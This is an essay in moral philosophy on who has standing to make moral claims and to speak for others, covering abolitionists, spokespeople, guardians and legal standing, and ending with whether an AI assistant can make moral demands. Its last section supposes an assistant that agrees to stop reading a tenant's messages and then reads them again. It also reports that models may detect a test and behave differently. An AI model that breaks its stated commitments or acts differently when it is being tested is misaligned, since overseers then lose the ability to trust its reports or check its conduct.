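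In the Prindle Institute interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, Anderson says that people who can impose moral rules on others tend to favour rules that suit themselves, and can shut out anyone who objects. Medical researchers use blinded trials to guard against wishful thinking, and Anderson thinks moral inquiry needs a comparable protection against the biases of power. For that, people with less power have to criticise the powerful to their faces and make it hard for them to carry on as usual.

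Arguments among the powerful didn't do this, even when they reached the right conclusion. Anderson's example is the eighteenth-century French philosopher Condorcet, who opposed slavery and supported equal rights for women. He wanted women to have their rights at once, because any delay would violate those rights. He admitted that slavery violated rights too, but proposed to free slaves gradually, over decades, so that their owners would not be ruined. Anderson attributes the difference to racial bias.

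Condorcet's proposal also shows what can go wrong when people discuss a claim without the claimants. Only the enslaved people themselves could have agreed to wait decades for their freedom, if anyone could. Condorcet, who was owed nothing, in effect agreed to the delay on their behalf.

Enslaved people were meanwhile showing their opposition by escaping, walking off plantations without a pass and breaking tools. Anderson treats each of these acts as a refusal to accept the system. For her, moral principles are principles that people "can will together", so mass refusal counts directly against a rule. She also points out that slaves kept fleeing north while free workers did not go south asking to be enslaved, which refuted the claim that slaves were better off than free workers. In her view, moral inquiry changes when the oppressed take part in it, because the powerful then have to answer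 to them instead of speculating about them.

This is plausible, but some effects of resistance don't depend on standing. The escapes were evidence of what slavery was like, and any newspaper could have reported them. Resistance can also cost people money. Anderson says that during the civil rights movement, northern businesses pressed southern branches of department stores to desegregate because they were starting to look bad. A manager who gave in for that reason was responding to pressure, and Darwall would say the manager had not yet accepted anyone's authority. Anderson could reply that powerful people seldom recognise a claim until pressure makes them listen. We would still need to know what the claim adds once they are listening.

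Some readers object that Anderson draws a general law from the history of slavery in one country. Laws now protect animals and young children, who never organised to demand protection, so mass resistance by the victims can't be the only way to improve how people treat them. Anderson could limit her conclusion to people who are able to make claims, but even for them, resistance is often not enough. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reports the historian Christopher Brown's view that slaves rebelled from time to time in many civilisations, yet no lasting moral campaign against slavery arose before the British one in the eighteenth century. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown traces that campaign to a group that formed in the late 1780s to persuade the British authorities to abolish the slave trade. This shows only that resistance by the enslaved had rarely led to abolition by itself;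 the campaigners may still have needed it to succeed.

### Douglass's refusal to argue

On 5 July 1852, Frederick Douglass gave a speech about what Independence Day meant to Black Americans. He had escaped from slavery and become one of the best-known abolitionists in the United States. In the speech, he imagined a listener advising him to argue more and denounce less, and he refused. "Where all is plain there is nothing to be argued," he said. Americans had already declared that men are entitled to liberty, and he thought everyone knew that their own enslavement would be wrong.

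In *Deliberation and Emancipation*, Yaure (2018) takes this refusal seriously as a political strategy. When people debated slavery, they also debated whether Black people were full members of the moral community. Douglass complained a few years later that the enslaved were on trial along with slavery. To argue politely that Black people were full members, he would have had to treat their membership as an open question.

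Yaure draws two reasons not to do this from the work of Douglass and his fellow Black abolitionist Martin Delany. One concerns the speaker's standing. If it is an open question whether Black people belong to the moral community, letting a Black man debate it as an equal seems to assume the answer. Defenders of slavery could therefore exclude him in the name of fairness, and Yaure says even white abolitionists took this worry seriously. Douglass would have helped to put his standing in doubt by agreeing to prove it.

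The other reason is that slavery's defenders could rig the debate. In a book on the condition of Black Americans, Delany spent about a hundred pages on what they had contributed to the country as soldiers, farmers, authors and businesspeople. He wrote that if this didn't entitle them to citizenship, nothing could entitle anyone to it. He then reprinted the full Fugitive Slave Act of 1850. As he described it, the Act let any white person claim a Black person as a slave and gave the accused no right to make a defence. Delany thought such laws stamped Black people with inferiority. White Americans could then use that inferiority to justify the laws, and more evidence of Black achievement would not stop them.

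Douglass and Delany disagreed about what to do instead. According to Yaure, Douglass thought he could advance the cause by declaring, and insisting, that Black people were members of the moral community. Delany thought white Americans would hear such a declaration as another premise to examine. He was describing a failure of uptake, in which people mistake a demand for an argument.

Douglass's refusal fits Darwall's view that nobody can derive authority from premises that don't already assume it. But the refusal also depended on what his audience already accepted. He could remind them of the Declaration of Independence because they had just celebrated it. He also pointed out that southern states punished slaves for crimes, which would make no sense unless slaves were responsible beings. Slaveholders held slaves accountable while denying that slaves could hold anyone accountable. The authorities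 later treated the Lees in much the same way.

Someone who had never accepted that all men are entitled to liberty could have dismissed the first reminder, as Korsgaard's commander can dismiss Darwall's argument for equality. Douglass still welcomed evidence, writing in 1855 that any facts that might enlighten the public about slavery were in order. Yaure presents the refusal to argue as one strategy Douglass tried, not as his only view. Douglass could consistently offer facts about what slavery did to people while refusing to debate whether he was entitled to object to it.

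### Whose criticism people take seriously

Psychologists have studied a less extreme version of the same problem. When someone objects to prejudice, listeners may attribute the objection to the prejudice or to the objector's personality. *Confronting for the Greater Good* (Drury, 2013) describes experiments by Kaiser and Miller in which people read about a Black student with a poor test score. They considered him more hypersensitive if he blamed racist graders than if he blamed a hard test. In a later experiment, a Black job applicant blamed an employer's prejudice for his rejection, and people thought he was overreacting even though they had read the hiring manager's openly racist remarks.

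Drury then compared reactions to the same complaint from different people. In his first experiment, 135 students at the University of Washington read a newspaper-style story in which a student teacher complained about a male teacher who never called on girls. The two versions differed only in whether the student teacher was "Amanda" or "Anthony". On a seven-point scale, men rated Amanda's complaint 4.15 for credibility and Anthony's 4.62. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Women's ratings of the two did not differ significantly. Men also thought Amanda was overreacting more than Anthony was.

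In a second experiment, Drury's team approached sixty people on campus who did not appear to be Black and gave them a similar story to read, in which either a Black or a White student teacher accused a White teacher of ignoring Black students. Readers rated the Black student teacher's credibility at 4.07 and the White one's at 4.80. They also thought the accused teacher was less likely to have discriminated when the accuser was Black. Both differences were statistically significant.

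Four further experiments gave little support to the result for sexism. In them, men took complaints from women about as seriously as complaints from men. One of these experiments, with 224 students, used a story in which "Rachel" or "David" overheard a supervisor say that he preferred to hire men. In a further experiment on racism, White participants found the Black critic less credible, but thought the behaviour equally racist whoever objected to it.

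Drury suspected that his seven experiments were too small, so he pooled the results from the 365 men and non-Black people who had read an ordinary complaint in any of them. They took complaints less seriously when they came from the targeted group, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.34). A single experiment would need about 220 people to have a good chance of detecting a difference this modest. The reader's sex mattered more. Among 894 people in four of the experiments, men took complaints about sexism less seriously than women did, whoever made them (d = 0.47). In *Allies against Sexism*, a review of research on men who oppose sexism, Drury and Kaiser (2014) note that men are less likely than women to recognise sexism at all.

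Other researchers have found similar differences, though not in every case. Czopp and Monteith (2003) and Rasinski and Czopp (2010) reported results suggesting that White Americans listen more readily to a White critic of racism than to a Black one. But when Gulker, Mark and Monteith told people that a test had shown they held sexist attitudes, the critic's gender made no difference. *Messengers Matter*, on gender equity in political science, reports that some men avoid hearing the case for it from women but are open to hearing it from a man.

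If men believe Anthony more readily than Amanda, that is a good reason for Anthony to speak up, but it gives him no authority that Amanda lacks. The experiments also don't compare a wronged person with a bystander, because Amanda belongs to the group the teacher treats badly but isn't one of the girls he ignores. In Darwall's terms, both student teachers have only representative authority. Drury asked readers whether the complaint was credible and whether the teacher had discriminated, not whether the teacher owed anyone an answer. His results therefore bear more directly on Fricker's testimonial injustice than on claimant injustice.

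An ally's words can also affect whether the wronged person makes her own claim. *Men as allies against sexism* describes two experiments, with 78 and 90 participants, in which a man or a woman suggested to targets of sexist treatment that the treatment was sexist. The targets were more self-confident and did better on a task when the suggestion came from a man. In the second experiment, they were also more likely to file a complaint. A man who acknowledges the sexism may reduce Carbonell's second obstacle, the expectation that nobody will recognise one's standing, by giving a woman reason to think that other men will acknowledge it too. She still makes any complaint herself, so he isn't acting as her spokesperson.

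Drury hoped to find something that targets of prejudice could do without an ally. He asked whether people would take targets more seriously if they explained how reducing prejudice benefits everyone, including the offender's group. When he pooled the experiments in which readers considered these wider benefits, the gap between targets and allies was smaller (d = 0.16) and no longer statistically significant. But that comparison included only 247 people, too few to show that the gap had disappeared.

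Even if the method works, it changes what the speaker is saying. A woman who tells her colleagues that less sexism would be good for men too may well persuade more of them. But she is giving them a reason that anyone could give, like the person in Darwall's example who tells the man standing on her foot that there would be less pain in the world if he got off it.

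## How one person can speak for another

If the landlord won't listen to his tenant, she can send someone he may take more seriously. A lawyer could write to him, or her tenants' association could take up her case. If she were a small child or in a coma, a guardian could act for her without instructions. The neighbour might ring the landlord on her behalf without telling her. Each could say exactly what she would have said, but not all could use her powers by saying it.

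### Messengers, agents, trustees and volunteers

The simplest kind of spokesperson passes on a message. Feinberg calls such a person a mouthpiece and compares him to a typewriter or a telephone. If the tenant asks the neighbour to tell the landlord that she insists on her heating, the demand is hers. The neighbour needs no standing of his own to deliver it, so the landlord can't dismiss it by saying "Look who's talking", even if the neighbour left his own lodger without heating last winter. But the neighbour has to deliver it accurately, because saying that she would be grateful for some heating would turn her demand into a plea.

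A lawyer usually has more freedom. Feinberg describes an expert who uses his own judgment in someone else's name, within agreed limits, and whose decisions bind that person. Suppose the tenant lets her lawyer settle, and he agrees that the landlord will buy her an electric heater and she will drop her complaint about the boiler. She has to accept this, even if she would have held out for more, because she gave him the power to change what the landlord owes her. She can normally give him new instructions or dismiss him, but she can't undo what he has already agreed.

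A guardian or trustee acts for someone who can't give instructions, and has to work out what would be good for that person. A neighbour who phones a tenant's landlord without being asked has no instructions either, but only because he didn't ask the tenant for any. On Darwall's account, the neighbour may still hold the landlord to his promise, as any member of the moral community may. He does so on his own authority, even if he tells the landlord that he is speaking for the tenant.

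A tenants' association is a harder case. Suppose the landlord made the same promise to all ten flats in the building, and the association votes seven to three to give up heating in return for lower rent. The vote releases him from his promise to the tenant only if she agreed, when she joined, to let a majority decide such things. If she joined just to get advice, he still owes her the heating, however large the majority.

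The table shows which of her powers each spokesperson can use. The guardian's column assumes that she can't act for herself.

| | Lawyer she hired | Tenants' association | Guardian | Neighbour acting unasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insist on the heating in her name | Yes | If she has agreed to this | Yes | No, but he can insist as anyone may |
| Release the landlord or settle with him | Within her instructions | If she has agreed to let it decide | Only if this is good for her | No |
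| Demand an apology in her name | Yes, if she wants one | If she has agreed to this | Yes | No, but he can say that the landlord owes her one |
| Forgive in her place | Disputed, but most philosophers say no | The same | No | No |
| Who can end the arrangement | The tenant | The tenant, by leaving | A court, or the tenant if she recovers | Nobody, but she can disown him |

The tenant can delegate some powers more easily than others. Her lawyer can give up her claim to compensation on her behalf, but only she can get over her resentment.

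### Claims on behalf of infants and animals

Suppose the landlord's boiler is leaking carbon monoxide into a room where the tenant's baby sleeps. The landlord surely owes it to the baby to fix the boiler, but the baby can't demand this, excuse him or accept an apology. If having a claim means being able to make one, he seems to owe her nothing.

Darwall says that nothing in the concept of a directed obligation limits it to people who have obligations in return. He writes that we might suppose we have such obligations to very young children and to other animals. He then sets these cases aside to focus on obligations between persons.

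Babies are an awkward case for Darwall because he holds that part of owing something to someone is that she may demand it at her own discretion, and a baby can't exercise discretion. He could say that her parents exercise it for her, or that obligations to babies lack this part. But if they lack it, it is harder to say that individual authority explains what it is to owe something to a person. Wallace avoids the problem by basing claims on interests.

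Legal philosophers have a similar dispute about rights. According to the will theory, you have a right if you control someone else's duty, meaning you can insist on it or waive it. According to the interest theory, it is enough that the duty protects your interests. H. L. A. Hart, who favoured the will theory, wrote in 1955 that it is wrong to ill-treat babies and animals but misleading to say that they have a right to proper treatment.

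Feinberg points out that courts already enforce babies' rights through proxies, and he sees no reason why a proxy couldn't make claims for a dog too. His opponents can object that no one can represent an animal. A cow can't give instructions to a mouthpiece, and it can't hire an agent, approve what he does, cancel the arrangement or tell him to waive its rights. Feinberg admits that representation usually involves these things but denies that it must. Some legal systems impose a lawyer on a defendant who doesn't want one, or who is absent from his own trial. Feinberg says that letting people speak for others who haven't consented may be unwise, but it isn't incoherent.

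The philosopher H. J. McCloskey objected that to represent someone is to represent their interests, and that animals have none. Feinberg agrees about representation, but he thinks interests come from wishes, urges and aims, and many animals have appetites and simple purposes. A trustee can therefore look after a dog's interests as well as its money.

Having interests doesn't show that anyone owes the dog anything. The legal scholar Louis Schwartz argued that laws against cruelty protect the feelings of animal lovers, not the animals. Feinberg finds this far-fetched, because animal lovers would hardly have such feelings unless they thought the animals deserved protection for their own sake. He thinks that if we ought to treat animals well for their own sake, and failing to do so would be an injustice to them, then they have rights.

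Feinberg goes further and says that the animal itself claims its rights through its human proxy. It is harder to see how the claim is the dog's own act, because the trustee makes every decision. The dog knows nothing about the embezzled money, and would behave the same whether its trustee sued for all of it, settled for half or never noticed the theft.

Hart later gave a good argument that a child's guardian exercises powers that belong to the child. The guardian can do only what the child could have done if she were competent, and when she grows up, she can use the same powers without anyone transferring them to her. But a dog will never take over from the trustee who holds money for it, so it seems more accurate to say that this trustee has powers of his own, which he must use for the dog's good. The dog may still have a claim to the money, but only people can make that claim.

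Trustees also can't be generous with other people's claims. If the landlord is short of money, the tenant may release him from his promise out of kindness, even if she will be cold. The baby's guardian may not give up the baby's claim out of kindness, because the baby, not the guardian, would bear the loss. He has to show that giving up the claim is good for the baby. So even when he can release someone from an obligation, he lacks the freedom that makes individual authority valuable to an adult.

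Korsgaard, in *The Claims of Animals and the Needs of Strangers*, uses "right" more narrowly, to mean a moral claim that the law may and ought to enforce. American animal welfare laws usually leave enforcement to officials, and an animal's representatives can't sue under them. So an animal can have a moral claim and legal protection even though no one may go to court in its name.

### Spokespeople nobody chose

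People also speak for competent adults without their consent. In *Speaking for Others*, the Stanford philosopher Wendy Salkin (2024) describes a neighbour who goes to a city council meeting to complain on her own behalf. The council members treat her complaints as the whole neighbourhood's, which makes her its representative.

Salkin calls someone like this neighbour an informal political representative, someone whom an audience treats as speaking or acting for others on a public matter, although nobody has formally elected or selected her. Salkin's *Speaking for Others* lists four ways an audience can confer this role, even without realizing it. It may attribute a person's statements to a group, treat her as a credible source about the group, rely on her to learn what the group wants, or invite her to stand in for it. She becomes the group's representative only for that audience and in that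 context, and she can't appoint herself. Darwall's "representative authority" differs because everyone has it, whether or not any audience treats them as a spokesperson.

Salkin's main example is the Black educator Booker T. Washington, who spoke to a mixed audience at an exposition in Atlanta in 1895. He called agitating for social equality "the extremest folly" and pledged the patient help of his race to white Southerners. Nobody had elected him, but Rufus Bullock, a former governor of Georgia, had introduced him as a representative of Black Americans, and presidents later asked his advice on race. Even W. E. B. Du Bois, one of his sharpest critics, described him as the recognised spokesman of ten million people.

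The role gives a spokesperson what Salkin calls the power to influence, the ability to shape an audience's beliefs about a group and what the group wants. This power can be great, but it is not a normative power. According to Salkin, a spokesperson can make concessions on the group's behalf only if the group itself has authorised them. Applause from white Southerners couldn't entitle Washington to give up other people's claims to equality, though it could make the white Southerners think he had. Du Bois complained that the public was only too willing to say, "If that is all you and your race ask, take it."

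Carbonell's claimants had standing but were not heard, while audiences listened to Washington as a spokesman whether or not he had the authority to concede anything. The first problem can make the second worse, because an audience that ignores the people with the claim can choose a spokesperson who asks for less. Malcolm X made this complaint in 1963 about Black leaders who, he said, had no Black following and owed their position to white people.

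Groups can authorise someone to speak for them without holding an election. *Democracy within, justice without* (Salkin, 2021) describes how this happened during the bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama. On 2 December 1955, Martin Luther King and two others decided that Black passengers should stop using the city's segregated buses. They knew they couldn't decide this alone, so they called a meeting of community leaders. Between forty and seventy came, but only about twenty remained when the meeting agreed to the boycott. Some 200 volunteers then delivered leaflets door to door. On Monday morning King drove around the city to see who was on the buses. The organisers had hoped 60 percent of Black passengers would stay away, and almost all did. Three or four thousand people listened to that evening's meeting over loudspeakers outside a full church.

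Staying off the buses was good evidence that Black Montgomerians wanted King to lead the boycott. It was weaker evidence about what else he could do on their behalf, since it didn't show what terms they would accept for riding again. Salkin says that authorisation of this kind gives a spokesperson more discretion, but only rarely the power to make binding commitments. She also warns against treating silence as consent, because oppressed people often have good reasons to keep quiet.

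### What spokespeople owe, and to whom

An oppressed group can't vote out a spokesperson it never elected, and it may have no one else to speak for it. Salkin therefore thinks its spokespeople have two sets of duties. The first, which she calls "democracy within", concerns how they treat the group. They must consult its members, tell them what they are doing, welcome criticism and tolerate dissent. They should also train possible rivals, so that the group doesn't depend on one person. The second set, "justice without", requires them to use their influence against the group's oppression.

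These duties can conflict. On 8 December 1955, King and his colleagues met privately with city officials and the bus company. Salkin imagines that the city offers them a good deal but needs an immediate answer. If King consults the passengers first, he will almost certainly lose the deal. She thinks he should normally consult them anyway, because otherwise he would be managing their lives, as their oppressors do. She allows exceptions if the group has authorised him to decide, if it has other ways to make itself heard, or, rarely, if the need is desperate, as when a deal would save people from violence.

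When a spokesperson can't consult a group directly, he should ask whoever knows the group best. For prisoners this might be their families or lawyers, and for young children the adults around them. Salkin calls this proxy consultation. A spokesperson can learn more about what children need this way, but he can't get their permission.

Salkin sorts the complaints that a group may make against its spokesperson into three types, two of which concern what he said and the procedure he followed. In 2015, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, claimed to speak for the entire Jewish people when he opposed a nuclear deal with Iran, and a critic objected to what he said, replying that 52 percent of American Jews supported President Obama's diplomacy. A procedural complaint might be that the spokesperson consulted nobody or favoured some members over others. The civil rights organiser Ella Baker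 made this type of complaint about the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which campaigned for voting rights and desegregated facilities while sharecroppers could barely afford a bus fare.

The third type concerns the spokesperson's power. The journalist George Monbiot complained that world leaders treated the singer Bono as the representative of Africa's poor and so didn't invite the poor themselves. Salkin calls this displacement. The complaint could hold even if everything Bono said was accurate and did some good, because it is about other people losing their chance to speak.

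Outsiders may still sometimes be the right people to speak. Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences gives Salkin's example of undocumented immigrants, who risk deportation if they speak publicly about their situation. She also thinks there can be reason to use an outsider when an audience is likely to disbelieve a member of the group, as Drury's readers tended to. Using an outsider may work, but it also lets the audience keep ignoring the people it disbelieves.

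Some people become spokespeople without agreeing to it. In *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* (2021), Salkin distinguishes those who object to the role from those who don't know they have it. For example, colleagues may take the opinion of the only Black person in a meeting as the opinion of Black people in general. Salkin thinks such a person can often refuse the duties that would otherwise come with the role, especially if they are demeaning or too burdensome. Before treating someone as a group's spokesperson, an audience should have good reason to think that the person knows enough, is willing, and has the group's authorisation or would get it.

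An audience that followed this last rule would seldom mistake influence for authority. But "would get it" is weak protection. A landlord who prefers dealing with the neighbour can easily persuade himself that the tenant would approve, so he should ask her if he can.

### Alcoff's objections to speaking and to silence

Salkin became interested in the subject partly through the philosopher Linda Alcoff's essay *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), which asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. One of Alcoff's examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote first-person accounts of the lives of Native Canadian women. At a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native writers asked Cameron to "move over" because her books were making it harder for them to get a hearing. She agreed.

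Alcoff gives two arguments against speaking freely for others. A speaker's social position affects what her words mean and how people take them, so she can't assume she is just passing on someone else's message. And privileged people have often worsened the oppression of the less privileged people they spoke for. Careful wording doesn't avoid these problems, because someone who says she is only speaking *about* a group may still shape what others think its members want.

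She is just as critical of people who conclude that they should never speak for anyone else. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on the essay describe three difficulties. If people may speak only for their own group, someone has to decide who belongs to it. A Native Canadian woman is a woman, a Canadian and a member of a particular nation, and may disagree with many people in each group. If people may speak only for themselves, they seem to give up their responsibility to speak out against oppression. And if only some people may speak for others, someone has to decide which ones.

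Alcoff also argues that speaking only for oneself still affects other people. If the neighbour says publicly that he has never had any trouble with the landlord, he makes the tenant's complaint less believable. His silence may also harm her if he is the only person the landlord listens to. Alcoff suspects that some people choose silence mainly to avoid criticism.

She proposes four practices instead of a rule. People should examine their urge to speak and often resist it, consider how their position affects what they say, remain accountable for their words, and look at the likely effects of speaking on the people they speak for. She gives these effects great weight, and asks whether speaking will help empower oppressed people.

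These are useful questions for the neighbour to ask before he calls, but he could answer them all conscientiously and still do something the tenant has told him not to do. Good effects may justify his call without authorising him to settle her claim. Similarly, in Darwall's example, the benefits of broccoli don't authorise parents to make demands of their adult daughter. Alcoff's demand for accountability comes closer to protecting the tenant, provided that the neighbour is accountable to her and not just to his own conscience.

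### Next friends, guardians and trees

Courts usually don't let one person speak for another. Darwall notes that if someone with a private claim prefers not to sue, other citizens generally can't sue for her. American courts make a few exceptions.

A child, or an adult who can't manage her own affairs, may sue through a guardian or a "next friend", someone who conducts the case without becoming a party to it. In *Whitmore v. Arkansas* (1990), the US Supreme Court required a next friend to explain why the person can't appear for himself, and to be truly dedicated to that person's best interests. Jonas Whitmore, a prisoner on death row, wanted to appeal the death sentence of another prisoner, Ronald Simmons. The court ruled that Whitmore couldn't appeal for Simmons, because Simmons was competent and had knowingly chosen not to appeal.

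People can sometimes rely on someone else's rights in their own case. In *Powers v. Ohio* (1991), a white defendant objected that the prosecutor had kept Black people off his jury. The Supreme Court let him raise the excluded jurors' rights because the exclusion harmed him too, he and the jurors had a common interest, and the jurors were unlikely to sue for themselves. An association may also sue for its members if they could have sued on their own, the case fits the association's purpose, and the court doesn't need each member to take part. So a tenants' association might ask a judge to order the heating back on, but each tenant would usually have to claim her own compensation.

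The law professor Christopher Stone proposed a much larger exception in *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), which argued that rivers, forests and other natural objects should have legal rights. For Stone, a legally protected object has rights only if it can bring a case in its own name, the court considers the injury to the object itself, and any remedy benefits it. If a factory poisons a river, the people downstream might sue over their own losses and accept a payment that leaves the river as dirty as before. A guardian for the river could ask for the cost of cleaning it.

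Stone was writing while the Supreme Court considered *Sierra Club v. Morton*, a case about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a valley in California. The Sierra Club, a conservation organisation, had sued without saying that the resort would harm any of its members. The court held that caring about the valley was not enough to let it sue. Justice William O. Douglas cited Stone in his dissent and argued that the valley itself should be able to sue. A 2017 law in New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, and the government and the Māori peoples of the river each choose one of the two people who speak for it.

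An obvious objection is that a guardian can't know what a river wants. Stone replied that he could tell when his lawn needed water with more certainty than the Attorney General could tell when the United States wanted to appeal. This is a good argument that a guardian can have a clear task. But a nation, unlike a lawn, has citizens who can object when its lawyers get things wrong. Feinberg would add that the lawn has no wishes or aims, and so no interests for a guardian to defend.

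Stone shows that lawmakers can give legal standing to almost anything by deciding who may sue in its name and who gets the benefit. They already do this for companies. But giving a river legal standing doesn't establish that it has moral status, or that its guardian is voicing a moral claim that belongs to the river.

In *Naruto v. Slater*, a macaque in Indonesia had taken photographs of himself with a photographer's camera, and the campaign group PETA sued for copyright as his next friend. While a federal appeals court was considering the case, PETA settled with the photographer and asked the judges to drop it, although the macaque was not a party to the settlement. The court ruled anyway in 2018. It doubted that PETA could act as the macaque's next friend, and it held that animals can't sue under the Copyright Act. The judges also wondered in their opinion whether the macaque, if he could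 understand what PETA had done, might sue it for putting its own interests first.

### Authorisation, answerability and correction

Three conditions recur in these cases. The person with the claim has authorised the spokesperson, the spokesperson has to answer to her for what he says, and she can correct or dismiss him.

Authorisation matters most when a spokesperson wants to change what others owe the person being represented. Without it, the neighbour can't release the landlord from an obligation to the tenant, and Washington can't concede anyone's claim to equality. Authorisation matters less for speaking up. A passer-by who sees smoke coming from the flat should ring the landlord at once, whether or not the tenant has authorised him to.

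If a spokesperson is answerable to the person he speaks for, she has grounds for complaint when he does badly. A lawyer she has authorised still has the power to settle her case even if he never returns her calls, but he wrongs her if he uses that power carelessly. A volunteer can make himself answerable to her without having any of her powers, and Salkin thinks unelected spokespeople should do this.

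The power to correct or dismiss a representative matters because people change their minds. In January a tenant may want her landlord to keep his promise, and by February she may prefer to forget about it. If she can't tell her lawyer so, the demand he makes will soon be his own rather than hers. This power also makes it safer to let people speak for others without being asked, since those others can contradict them, although W. E. B. Du Bois's experience with Booker T. Washington suggests that an audience may go on listening to the first speaker.

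Babies and animals can't meet any of these conditions. A court or a family chooses their spokesperson, reviews what he does and replaces him if necessary. A child may later speak for herself and hold her guardian to account, but an animal never will, so its protection depends entirely on other people watching the trustee.

The tenant needs no such substitute, and a neighbour who wants to help can easily respect this. He can tell the landlord that she hasn't asked him to call, let her know what he said, and stop if she objects. If the landlord then offers him a deal, he can give the landlord her phone number.

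## Can an AI make a moral demand of its own?

Suppose the landlord uses an AI assistant to manage his building, and in January he tells it to switch off the heating in the tenant's flat. The assistant replies that he promised her heating all winter, that breaking the promise would be wrong, and that he must leave the boiler on. Nobody has asked it to speak for her. Its reply is much like the stranger's letter, and on Darwall's account the stranger was holding the landlord to a demand that anyone may make. Is the assistant doing that too?

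Under Darwall's felicity conditions, a speaker must have the authority to make a demand, and he thinks anyone with second-personal competence has the authority to make moral demands. To have this competence, the assistant would need to recognise a demand made of it, comply because the demand was legitimate, and hold itself responsible if it didn't comply. Whether the assistant can make a moral demand of the landlord therefore depends largely on whether the landlord could make one of the assistant.

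### Caligula's horse

Three philosophers at Umeå University in Sweden think he couldn't. In *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2025), van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen discuss chatbots built on large language models, which are neural networks that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict how a passage will continue. Starting from Darwall's theory, they argue that people demean themselves when they treat a chatbot as a moral equal. Their argument runs roughly like this:

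1. If you accept that someone may make moral demands of you, you accept that they have a kind of authority over you.
2. Between members of the moral community this demeans nobody, because each has the same authority over the other.
3. If you accept such authority in something that can't recognise yours, you put yourself beneath it.
4. Chatbots can't recognise anyone's authority, because they can't respond to moral reasons or have attitudes such as respect.
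5. So if you treat a chatbot as having moral authority, you put yourself beneath it and fail to respect yourself.

According to legend, the Roman emperor Caligula wanted to make his horse Incitatus a consul. Van der Rijt and colleagues imagine senators who have to heed the horse's "opinions" and try to treat him as someone with moral claims on them. Incitatus doesn't understand what a claim is, so the senators give him authority over them but get none over him. Van der Rijt and colleagues think chatbots are more insidious, because they imitate recognition and respect so well that people may start treating them as equals without noticing, whereas nobody would mistake the horse for a colleague.

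Korsgaard's soldier would reject the third step, since he sees nothing demeaning in obeying a commander over whom he claims no authority. But the commander's authority comes from her rank. If moral authority comes from a standing that all persons share, as Darwall thinks, then you have it over anyone who has it over you.

The third step also doesn't imply that it is demeaning to treat something well when it can't do the same for you. Babies can't recognise anyone's authority, but parents don't demean themselves by getting up in the night to feed them. The parents are responding to the baby's needs, and perhaps to her claims, without thinking she is giving them orders.

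But the horse example makes this step look more obvious than it is. The senators know that Incitatus has no authority, and they defer to him because they are afraid of Caligula. Caligula is humiliating them, and he could have done it just as well by making them bow to a chair. Van der Rijt and colleagues agree that pressure matters. They think it is harmless to thank your toaster, but degrading if somebody insists that you thank it and sound as if you mean it. They see a milder version of this pressure when a company makes its customers take their complaints to a chatbot.

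In that case, though, the company is insulting the customers. To show that people wrong *themselves*, the argument needs a case with no one in Caligula's role, such as a senator who goes home and sincerely begs the horse's pardon for speaking out of turn. He does seem to have lowered himself, but it is harder to say whether he has failed in a duty or is just badly mistaken about what horses are.

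### What language models lack

The fourth step depends on what AI systems can do, which has changed since the paper appeared. The paper reported a dominant view that language models have no consciousness, beliefs, desires or emotions, and that the word "I" in their output refers to no single agent. Some of its examples came from Microsoft's Copilot in autumn 2024. In one, a user kept asking for an offensive joke, and Copilot replied that it was important to consider the impact jokes can have.

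Part of this description is now out of date. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, report that leading models can identify what matters morally in unfamiliar cases and reach reasoned judgments about them. When someone rewords a case, the models' judgments change less than most people's do. They can also guide their behaviour by long documents that describe values as well as rules. Some philosophers now defend theories on which a system could have beliefs and desires without being conscious. So if responding to moral reasons means working out what they support, it is no longer safe to say that models can't do it.

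Howells-Whitaker and Lazar call models "deeply inconstant" and say that nobody yet knows how to turn models' moral understanding into wise action. That understanding is also uneven. In one study they cite, models' moral reasoning matched or beat people's when the important features of a case were clear, but was worse than people's when they weren't.

This inconstancy matters because second-personal competence includes holding oneself to a demand as well as understanding it. Suppose the tenant tells the landlord's assistant to stop reading her messages. The assistant might correctly explain why she is entitled to demand this, agree to stop, and then read them again the next day. She would accuse a person who did this of breaking his word, but with the assistant it is unclear whether anything was ever holding itself to the agreement.

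Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest a way to test whether an AI acts from a commitment or only in line with it. People act from a commitment if they would keep to it even when it stopped suiting them. Researchers can't rerun a citizen's life to check this, but they can put the same AI system through a vote many times, sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, and see whether it sticks to fair terms. However, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, and the reasoning it writes down isn't always what causes its action. Researchers may be able to get around the second problem by studying models' internal workings.

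The fourth step is therefore still plausible in a narrower form. Today's models can often work out what a demand requires, but they don't reliably hold themselves to it. This claim is weaker than the one in the 2025 paper, and a later system could make it false.

### Heeding an objection without deferring

Even if every step of the argument is right, the landlord can leave the heating on without demeaning himself. If the assistant reminds him of his promise and he acts on that promise, he is accepting only the tenant's authority.

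Van der Rijt and colleagues separate respect from compliance. You can respect someone's demand and still refuse it, if you take it seriously and explain why you refuse. You can also comply without respect, as people do when they leave a building because the fire alarm is ringing. They also see no harm in asking a chatbot for the weather in Oslo.

They are more worried about requests that call for judgment. If you ask a chatbot to plan your week to get more work done without neglecting your friends, you rely on it to judge what counts as neglect, and they think the chatbot has no view on that. They would presumably object to a landlord who asked his assistant whether breaking the promise was wrong and then did whatever it said.

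But such a landlord would be treating the assistant as an expert, like Darwall's expert in Chinese cooking, whose advice nobody has to follow. He may be lazy to rely on software for his moral thinking, and he may get bad advice, but he hasn't submitted to the assistant.

But if he began to justify himself to the assistant, begged it to excuse him, or felt guilty about letting it down, he would be treating himself as answerable to it, which, according to the dignity argument, he should avoid. The argument gives him no reason, though, to ignore what the assistant has told him about the tenant. If he switched off her heating to prove that he doesn't take orders from software, he would be defending his own dignity by disregarding hers.

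### Speech that commits nobody

People who make demands also take on commitments. If the stranger accuses the landlord of breaking his promise, but the tenant had released him from it that morning, the stranger owes the landlord an apology. It is hard to say who would owe the landlord an apology if the assistant made the same mistake.

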